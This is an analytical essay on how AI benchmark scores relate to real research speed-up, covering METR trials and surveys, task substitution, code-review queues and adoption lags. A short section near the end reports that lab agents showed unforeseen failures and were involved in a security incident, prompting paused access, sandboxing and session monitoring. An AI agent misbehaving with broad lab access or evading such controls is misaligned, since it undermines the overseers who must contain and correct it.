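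In the trial, models that scored above experts on written tests gave novices little or no measurable help in completing the work, so a benchmark result may not carry over to a different kind of user. The trial doesn't show how much AI speeds up machine-learning research, which is mostly digital and done by experts.

### Trials on machine-learning research

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned researchers at leading AI laboratories to do machine-learning research with or without AI. Such a trial would most directly show how benchmark scores relate to the speed of their work. METR studied such researchers in its assessment of Anthropic, but relied on other evidence, including the company's internal data and what employees said.

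Two randomised studies come close, in some respects, to testing whether AI assistance speeds up research. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people with master's degrees in data science reproduced results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, each working on five papers with an agent and five without. All five were also co-authors of the study, and reproducing a published result is only a small part of research. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) is far larger, with 34,340 manuscripts initially randomised, and its participants were working scientists. But it tests whether AI feedback on a draft changes how they revise it and which tools they adopt, not whether they do research faster.

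The most relevant new evidence is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

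Everyone in the pilot had AI and worked on the same task, so participants could not withhold tasks and did not have to go back to working without AI. However, the pilot can measure only the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from using AI. It also covers only one task, which has a numerical score to improve, like the problems in RE-Bench.

The 1.8 figure is a ratio of times, so it can be large even when the results differ only slightly. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 make nearly all their progress in the first five hours and then barely improve. People with a slightly better model could then match that final result hours earlier. The value of this saved time to a laboratory depends on how much the last improvement is worth and on what the researchers do with the extra hours.

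## From faster tasks to more valuable work

When AI makes some tasks much quicker, people do more of them, including tasks that weren't worth the time before. Because of this shift, called task substitution, a researcher can finish her day's tasks several times as fast as she could without AI and still achieve only a little more.

In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) supposes that he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT to produce literature reviews that would take him eight hours by hand. Measured by the time it would take by hand, the work he does in an eight-hour day rises to about 16 hours. This measure greatly overstates what he has gained, because without AI he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews.

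### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR defines old tasks as the ones a person would do on a typical day without AI. New tasks are the ones she does on a typical day once AI is available, whether or not she uses AI for all of them. This gives two measures of time saved:

- Old-task uplift is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.

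- New-task uplift is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.

METR's result is that, under some assumptions, value uplift (the rise in the worth of what she produces) lies between them:

$$\text{old-task uplift} \le \text{value uplift} \le \text{new-task uplift}$$

METR illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take her an hour, and she writes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request. She still spends half her day on each kind of task, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, her old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a value uplift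 of 1.41.

The bounds are much further apart when AI speeds up some tasks far more than others. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. Old-task uplift is then 1.67, value uplift is 2.24 and new-task uplift is 3. Large differences between tasks seem common. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which covers workers in many occupations, reports that the task with the largest saving accounts for about 70% of the total time a user saves.

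### Why value lies between the two

The reasoning comes from price indices. Statisticians can measure a change in the cost of living by pricing a fixed basket of goods. When some prices fall, the basket people used to buy understates their gain, because it misses the benefit of switching to what has become cheap. The basket they buy afterwards overstates it, because it includes things they would never have bought at the old prices. The economist Konüs published the result in 1924. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, apply it to working time, treating the hours a task takes as its price:

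$$\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \;\le\; \frac{V(x^1)}{V(x^0)} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

Here $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ are the hours that task $j$ takes without and with AI, $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ are how many times the person does it without and with AI, and $V$ is the value of everything she does.

METR's first example shows why both bounds hold. With AI, the engineer could finish her old tasks in six hours, so in eight hours she could do 1.33 times as many of each. If 1.33 times as much of everything is worth 1.33 times as much, she can get a value uplift of 1.33 without changing her mix of tasks. She would change the mix only if that produced more value, so her value uplift is at least 1.33.

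Before AI, her new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so in eight hours she could have done two-thirds of each, for two-thirds of her new day's value. She chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so her old day must have been worth at least that much. Her new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times her old one.

### Cadillac tasks

New-task uplift can be much larger than value uplift. For example, a data dashboard might take a researcher 40 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI. If she builds it with AI but wouldn't have built it by hand, the dashboard is worth between one and 40 hours of her time. If it is worth two hours, she gains one hour, but new-task uplift counts a saving of 39.

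METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that a person does only because AI has made it easy. Cunningham and Whitfill show that when people take on such tasks, new-task uplift can overstate the gain by an arbitrarily large factor. One of them had built almost no personal apps until Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. They take this as evidence that the apps weren't worth much compared with the effort of building them without AI. They suspect that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers say AI makes them two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

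*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 132 of the company's engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Some of it was nice-to-have, such as interactive dashboards, but some was exploratory research that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. One researcher described running many copies of Claude on different approaches to a problem. Such research could be very valuable, so the 27% isn't a measure of wasted effort.

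The staff also reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task while producing considerably more. One would expect this if they used much of the time they saved on a task to do more work of the same kind. Anthropic couldn't tell how they spent the rest.

### How much substitution matters

Cunningham gives a formula for the gain in output when AI speeds up some tasks by a factor $\beta$. If those tasks took up a share $s$ of a person's time before AI, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of substitution between them and her other tasks, her output rises by a factor of

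$$\left[(1-s) + s\,\beta^{\varepsilon-1}\right]^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, she needs the tasks in fixed proportions, and the gain equals old-task uplift. When $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula becomes $\beta^s$, and she spends the same share of her time on the faster tasks as before. When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, she spends a larger share of her time on them.

The result depends greatly on whether someone measures the share of time before or after people start using AI. The table gives Cunningham's figures for a fivefold speed-up on tasks that fill 10% of a person's time:

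| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the 10% is the share before AI | Gain if the 10% is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up tasks that substitute for other work, so the elasticity is above 1. If he is right, multiplying the speed-up by the share of time people now spend using AI overstates the gain. The error can be large even at an elasticity of 1. If he spent five minutes a day on his literature reviews both before and after AI, the formula gives a gain of about 5% rather than the apparent doubling.

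Someone who knows the share before and after can estimate the elasticity, but it may change as tasks take less time. Cunningham compares this with a technology that turns lead into gold. A slightly lower price for gold would barely change what people make from it, but at a low enough price they would start using it in place of steel and bronze. Measurements from a period when AI saved a little time may therefore be a poor guide to what people do when it saves a lot.

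Substitution can also be hidden inside a category of work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* put the aggregate productivity gain at roughly 17%. According to METR's summary of the reasoning, people regularly use Claude for about 11% (weighted by wages) of the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and Claude cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. The database describes old tasks, so one might expect the estimate to be too low.

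METR thinks this estimate is probably too high. Translating one paragraph may be five times as fast with Claude, but the database's category covers translating written materials in general. If people use Claude mostly for the translations it speeds up most, the fivefold figure doesn't apply to all the translating they did before. Using a benchmark of coding tasks to estimate the speed-up on all of a laboratory's coding can lead to the same error.

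### When people don't choose well

The inequality requires people to allocate their time to maximise value, with accurate beliefs about how much AI speeds up each task. Suppose METR's engineer enjoys using AI to write pull requests so much that she spends seven hours a day on them and writes 14, along with a single document. The value of her day falls from 4 to about 3.7, a value uplift of 0.94, although old-task uplift is still 1.33. METR (2026) lists the fun of writing code with AI as a possible reason why Anthropic's researchers might produce much more code without a matching rise in research value.

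Value uplift can also be higher than new-task uplift if people chose badly before AI. Suppose the engineer used to avoid pull requests, and wrote seven documents and only one pull request a day, worth about 2.6 in total. Once AI makes pull requests less tedious, she writes four documents and eight pull requests a day, worth 5.7. Her value uplift is 2.1, but her new-task uplift is only 1.5. This is plausible because Anthropic's staff said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, and some said Claude helped them stop procrastinating.

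People may also be wrong about how much time AI saves, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Others may use AI tools that currently slow them down because they expect the practice to help later. And a person's goals may differ from her laboratory's. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* points out that workers can use the time they save to do the same work with less effort, or to replace drudgery with tasks they find fulfilling. Both make workers better off but may not change their measured output.

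Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. That can be false in research if good ideas are scarce. For the hypothetical team whose researchers went from eight experiments a month to 40, old-task uplift is 1.67, value uplift is 1.8 and new-task uplift is 3. If the 32 extra experiments were worth 0.5 points each instead of 2.5, value uplift would be only 1.16. Each researcher could still do her old month's work in 96 hours instead of 160, but she would have little valuable work to do in the 64 hours saved.

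### Which tasks a benchmark resembles

Even if we could convert benchmark scores perfectly into time saved, we would learn only how much AI speeds up the benchmark's own tasks. How that speedup differs from value uplift depends partly on whether those tasks are more like the ones researchers did before they had AI or the ones they do with it.

SWE-bench Verified and PaperBench consist of work that people have already done without AI, and the problems in RE-Bench resemble such work. Like old tasks, they should understate value uplift, because they miss the gain from switching to tasks that AI has made much faster. But they include only some of the old tasks. Witkin quotes METR as acknowledging that automatic scoring tends to make its time-horizon tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. AI probably speeds up tasks of this kind the most.

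Leaving out the slow tasks can matter more than leaving out substitution. In METR's second example, a benchmark of only pull requests would show a speed-up of 5, above even the new-task uplift of 3. Most research suites probably also overstate the speed-up, at least for agents reliable enough to save time on the tasks they contain. Weighting each kind of task by the share of time researchers spent on it before AI, and including the work that has no benchmark, could reduce the error.

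MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR helped develop, is closer to new tasks. It asks agents to reproduce existing software, and they can already complete some projects that would take a person weeks. METR cautions that these projects aren't necessarily representative of software engineering. People seldom rewrite existing programs by hand, so the time an agent saves on such a project could greatly overstate the project's value.

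METR's newer tests include more of the work that AI does badly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff designed evaluations before AI, so including that task makes the suite more like the work they did then.

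A widening gap between benchmarks and valuable work would be more serious than a constant one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for a widening gap by distinguishing narrow AI capabilities from broad ones. In its models, AI could get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving at other economically valuable tasks. The paper does not measure whether this happens.

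Randomised trials have a related problem. The developers in METR's trials chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so METR thinks the tasks were plausibly somewhere between those they would choose without AI and those they would choose with it. In the second trial, some developers told METR (2026) that AI agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted, so differences in time may not match differences in value. METR's November pilot avoided differences in task choice by giving everyone the same task, but it couldn't measure any gain from choosing different work.

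The set of old tasks also changes as researchers adopt AI. To predict what the next model will add, a forecaster needs to start from what researchers do with the current one. A benchmark suite from 2024 may no longer resemble that work, even if it was a good sample of researchers' work at the time.

### Asking people about value

In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR tried to measure value directly by surveying 349 people in technical jobs between February and April 2026. The largest group was academics and PhD students (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48).

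METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI. The median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, while the median speedup was 3 times.

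One would expect the figure for speed to be larger if people have taken on new tasks, and METR was surprised that the difference wasn't even larger. It gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That alone makes the week's work 3.9 times as fast ($0.9 + 0.1 \times 30$), even if the website is worth very little.

The respondents aren't a representative sample. METR found them mainly through GitHub, academic directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views on AI or thought about it more than most people. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR paid about 70% of them, an average of $200 each.

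METR removed 10 of the 359 respondents for repeated anomalies, such as work-time shares that added up to far more than 100%. The remaining answers were broadly consistent, but not exactly. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value last month without AI, but answers to these two questions differed noticeably. Consistency is also limited evidence of accuracy, because a person can make the same mistake in every answer.

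METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group it examined. They may have lowered their estimates, perhaps too far, because they knew that developers in METR's trial had overestimated their speed. Their work may also differ from other groups' work, or offer fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff's estimates are more accurate than other groups'.

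METR looked closely at the answers of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match its impression of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two. These findings are a reason to distrust very high answers, but they are weaker evidence about the median.

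The survey's medians are also high compared with experimental results. They imply gains in value of 40–100%, whereas a review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. But the most relevant experiments mostly date from 2024 or earlier, so better models since then could explain part of the difference.

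Surveys are still useful because they can cover all of a person's work, including tasks that nobody would do without AI and benefits other than saved time. Participants don't have to give up AI, and a company can cheaply survey its own researchers. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about employees in general, since they may judge the gain more objectively than the employees themselves.

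### Errors that change over time

Respondents recalled a value uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. If they exaggerated all three figures by the same factor, the growth between them would still be correct, and value uplift would have grown by a factor of 1.5 from 2025 to 2026.

Small changes in the respondents' error would greatly change the estimate of that growth. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed-up by about half. If respondents made the same error about value in 2025, the true uplift then was about 0.87. If their 2026 answer of 2 is accurate, uplift more than doubled in a year. If they exaggerated by a factor of two in 2026, the true uplift was 1, only 15% higher than in 2025.

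The error may change over time. METR says the developers in its first trial didn't seem to choose different tasks because of AI, so speed and value probably moved together more closely than they do now. As Cadillac tasks become more common, people who answer a question about value by thinking about speed will exaggerate more. People may also find it harder to imagine working without AI as they do less of it. But those who learn about METR's findings may exaggerate less.

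The same problem affects the informal polls at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that self-reported productivity in these polls doubled within a few months, to about 12 times the level without AI. Better models could have caused the rise, but so could a shift towards tasks that would take a very long time by hand. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

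Respondents also estimated the survey's figure for 2025 from memory in 2026, and their beliefs about AI by then may have influenced it. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether the uplift they report in 2027 matches the 2.5 they forecast, although both figures would still be self-reports.

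## Adoption lags and the cost of fitting agents into research work

A model that could make researchers' work more valuable may take months to benefit a team. Someone has to connect the agent to the team's code and computers and decide what it may do. Researchers have to learn which tasks to give it, and someone has to review its output. A benchmark score doesn't reflect this work, because the evaluators set up the machine, files and permissions before the test begins.

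### One-off and recurring costs

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that an agent meant to automate AI research needs extensive access to a company's code, its training infrastructure and the compute for experiments. That access also increases the damage the agent can do if it misbehaves, so engineers have to decide what it may read, change and spend, and build controls to enforce those limits. The team may also have to document its unwritten conventions.

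A team does most of this work once, but some of it recurs with every task, including briefing the agent, checking its output and paying to run the model. If the set-up takes $F$ hours and each delegated task then saves $s$ hours, the team breaks even after $F/s$ tasks. In the earlier example of a four-hour task with an hour of briefing and checking, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time saves 2.2 hours per task on average, so a team would recover a 66-hour set-up after 30 tasks. At ten such tasks a month, that would take three months.

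A team has to repeat some of its one-off set-up work when the model changes. If it redoes half of its set-up every three months, that adds 33 hours per 30 tasks, or 1.1 hours per task, and halves the saving. Frequent new models can raise benchmark scores while keeping teams permanently busy adapting to them.

### When waiting for review cancels the gain

In most software teams, a colleague reviews each change before it is merged into the shared code. If agents help people write more changes and the reviewers' capacity stays the same, changes wait longer for review.

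Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, and reviewers can handle an average of $\mu$ per day. In the simplest queueing model, where review times also vary randomly, the average time from submission to approval is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast as $\lambda$ approaches $\mu$. If a change takes $D$ days to write without AI, and agents halve that time and double the number of submissions, waiting cancels the gain when

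$$\frac{D}{2} = \frac{1}{\mu - 2\lambda} - \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The table shows the average time from starting a change to getting it approved, assuming a change takes one working day to write without AI and reviewers can handle ten changes a day.

| Submitted per day before AI | Reviewers' busy time, before and after | Total time before AI | Total time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20%, 40% | 1.13 days | 0.67 days |
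| 3 | 30%, 60% | 1.14 days | 0.75 days |
| 4 | 40%, 80% | 1.17 days | 1 day |
| 4.5 | 45%, 90% | 1.18 days | 1.5 days |
| 5 | 50%, 100% | 1.2 days | Grows without limit |

The gain disappears at about 4.3 submissions a day, a rate that kept reviewers busy only 43% of the time before AI. Above that rate, each change takes longer than it did before AI, even though people write it twice as fast.

A longer wait doesn't necessarily reduce output, because a developer can start another change in the meantime. In the 4.5 row, the team still merges twice as many changes as before. Output stops rising only when the reviewers have no time left. If they were busy 80% of the time before AI, the team can merge at most 1.25 times as many changes, however fast it writes them. Waiting does more harm in research when the researcher needs one result to decide what to try next.

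Reviewers are usually developers too, so a team can also move hours from writing to reviewing. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, halving the writing time cuts the total from five hours to three, and a team that rebalances its time can merge 1.67 times as many changes. Alternatively, the team can review less or have AI do the reviewing.

### A company that set out to double its output

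*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a business-software company that did much of this. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company set no limit on AI tool spending per person. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

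The company took ten months to reach its target. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the company announced the target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. In the event study, which aligns developers by the month they adopted AI, adoption multiplied output by an estimated 1.5 after three months and 2 after nine.

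Not all of these numbers measure the effect of AI, because developers chose when to adopt it and output across the company was rising anyway. The study therefore compares each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month. Its main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the April 2026 level of use. The average effect of adoption over the whole period is smaller, from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

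The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, which suggests that the target wasn't met just by splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. These figures don't measure the value of the added code, and longer AI-written code may do no more than shorter human-written code.

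The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company closed the gap mainly by changing who did the reviewing:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The queue behaved roughly as the model predicts. In 2025, as submissions outgrew review capacity, the time from first commit to merging rose to more than about 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. That figure fell in 2026, mostly because fewer pull requests went through careful human review. Among those that did, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the increase.

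The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers didn't seem to spend disproportionately more time fixing AI-written code. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held up. A company that reviews less closely will merge more changes it should have rejected, and maintenance problems may take years to appear.

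Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. He et al. found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds. The longer review times and the additional rounds both suggest that each AI-written change creates extra work for reviewers, even after they are used to the tools.

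The models improved during the study, so the slow rise may not be due only to people learning. Three new Claude models came out in that time, and He and colleagues could not separate their effects from those of practice. When they added a fictitious release to the analysis, in a month without a real one, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. So the nine months it took to double output doesn't measure how long a team needs to adapt to a given model.

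### From written code to software that people use

Code also has to pass through later stages before anyone benefits from it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With autocomplete, developers made 40% more commits (saved bundles of changes). Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%.

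Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code makes up for very little missing human effort. For a single stage, such a model can take the form

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the output of the previous stage, $H$ is human effort, and the equal weights are chosen for illustration. If $H$ stays the same and $X$ rises 2.8-fold, as commits did, $Y$ rises only 1.24-fold. An unlimited supply of code would raise it only 1.26-fold. More human effort at the later stage, or AI that can do some of that stage's work, would help far more than faster coding.

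The gain seems to shrink again when software reaches users. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data don't show which.

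A 30% increase in releases may understate the gain at the production stage. A team that publishes an update every month can put twice as much into each one without publishing more often. The estimates also leave out most enterprise software and software that companies write only for themselves, the kind that matters most for AI research.

### How closely a laboratory resembles these companies

App downloads are weak evidence about a laboratory's research. Its researchers use their own code, so a better training tool can be useful the day they finish it, before anyone outside the laboratory discovers it. Much research code is also temporary, and a script for one experiment may need no review. But a mistake in the code for a large training run can do far more damage than a bug in an ordinary app.

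The gains from AI may also depend on the age of the code. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers working on large, mature projects. Laboratories with newer code might therefore gain more than an ordinary firm. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

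Ordinary companies are probably most informative about code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that difference, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Since their rate was already low, they may always have worked with less supervision.

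Anthropic has made the same kind of change internally. An AI reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. It is a useful addition to human review, but in a retrospective test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for Claude. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

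Laboratories have a clear advantage because they build the models and use them before anyone else. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its release, according to Delaney and colleagues, and Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Laboratory staff can also ask the people who made a tool to fix it. If benchmark scores appear only at release, a laboratory's speed-up could begin before the public score that is supposed to predict it.

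Researchers who get a model early still have to change how they work, and six weeks is short compared with the nine months it took for output to double at the company with the target. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that going from coding by hand to running three or four agents is a large gain, but that few people could find useful work for 30 or 40 every day. It also predicts that disputes over who gets chips and money will continue however good the models become. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, but both obstacles would exist inside a laboratory as much as elsewhere.

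### Safety limits on internal use

A laboratory may also have a capable model that its own staff can't fully use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after writing new tests, improving the model's behaviour, adding monitoring, and giving users more control. The model could do the long tasks throughout, so a capability score would not have shown the interruption.

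The following month, after a serious security incident involving its agents, OpenAI tightened its safeguards on developing and testing models. Its statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* reports that the changes include cutting models off from the internet, running untrusted code in stronger isolation, reducing privileges and monitoring long sessions more closely.

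Anthropic has also accepted a limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. That wait would take up a third of a six-week head start.

A short pause reduces the average gain from agents only modestly. If agents raise a team's output by 40% and the team loses access for two weeks out of twelve, its average gain over the period is still 33%. Permanent controls can reduce the gain more because they affect every task. In the four-hour example, delegation makes the person 2.2 times as fast. If new permissions and checks add 30 minutes of her time to each task, the speedup falls to 1.7 times. But automatic controls may take very little of her time, and an agent she can trust with more access might save her time. No public data show how much research time either company has lost to these restrictions.

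### The productivity J-curve

Economists have a general account of why the gains from a new technology arrive late. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) applies it to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which have uses throughout the economy. A firm that adopts one has to design new processes, train its workers and reorganise production. This takes time and money, but official statistics don't count most of the results as assets or output.

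In the early years, the firm therefore seems to use more resources without producing more, so statistics understate its productivity growth. Later, the new processes and skills help to produce measured output but aren't counted as inputs, so statistics overstate productivity growth. Over time, the error falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. This can take a long time. Factories took about a generation to benefit fully from electricity because people had to rethink their layouts. In the 2021 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if hidden investments connected with computer hardware and software were counted.

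The early fall in productivity can also be a real loss. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied US manufacturers using survey data from 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.3% for each standard deviation on an index of AI use. When the researchers used a method meant to separate cause from correlation, they estimated a loss of about 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and they warn against applying this estimate to digitally advanced ones. Stocks of half-finished goods also grew, which points to disrupted production and not just missing entries in the accounts.

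Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster on average. Young firms fared better than old ones, and about half of the productivity loss at older plants was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked. AI laboratories in 2026 are very different from factories in 2017. They are younger, work mostly with software, and can reorganise without moving machines, so I expect any dip in productivity to be shorter there.

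The J-curve predicts that research benchmark scores will rise before measured speed-up does. Suppose a laboratory's researchers spend a fifth of their time for one quarter setting up agents, which then raise their output by 30%. Measured output falls to 80% of its original level, then rises to 130%. Anyone comparing the two quarters will see a 1.6-fold increase and may credit it to whichever model came out in between. First-quarter data would suggest that benchmarks are useless as predictors, while second-quarter data would greatly exaggerate the importance of the newest score.

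### Telling a lag from a lasting gap

A lag delays the gain implied by a score, while a lasting gap means that part of the gain never arrives. The two can look identical while models are improving steadily, just as a constant discount on time horizons looks like a fixed delay. If the gain from making full use of its models doubles every four months, a laboratory that stays four months behind always gets half of the possible gain, as does one with a permanent bottleneck that wastes half of it. A nine-month lag would look like a bottleneck that wastes about four-fifths.

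Keeping the model the same can show whether researchers are still adapting to agents or something permanent is holding them back. Their output keeps rising for months after the last upgrade in the first case and levels off in the second. Another test is to change the suspected bottleneck. Extra reviewers should help quickly if review is the constraint, but do little if people are still learning what to delegate.

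By this standard, the existing studies leave the matter open. Rising output at the company with the doubling target would fit a lag, but its developers kept getting better models, which could also explain the rise. Its slow queue for careful human review looks more like a lasting gap, which the company avoided by sending fewer changes through the queue. Safety limits can delay the gain if they are temporary or remove part of it if they are permanent. If restrictions tighten as models become more capable, the gap between what agents can do on a test and what a laboratory lets them do will widen.

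## From researcher output to the pace of a laboratory

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. If every project needs the same mix of the two, instant coding would only double her output, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If coding takes a share $s$ of her time and AI makes it $g$ times as fast, her output rises by a factor of

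$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}$$

When $s$ is one half, coding five times as fast raises her output by a factor of 1.67, and coding fifty times as fast raises it by 1.96.

Whole organisations run into the same limit. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Its employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

But people change their mix of work when AI speeds up part of it, so Amdahl's law can understate the gain. Economists account for this with a production function, a formula that relates output to the amount of each input.

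### Two production functions

The simplest one in common use is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y = q_c^{\,s}\, q_o^{\,1-s}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_c$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of everything else, and $s$ is the share of time spent on coding before AI. When $s$ is one half, each doubling of the code multiplies output by 1.41, so output has no ceiling but grows more slowly than the code.

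The constant-elasticity function (CES) is more general:

$$Y = \left[s\,q_c^{\,\rho} + (1-s)\,q_o^{\,\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between code and everything else. Amdahl's law holds when $\sigma$ is 0, and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas when it is 1. Economists call the inputs complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When they are complements, a shortage of one limits what the other can add.

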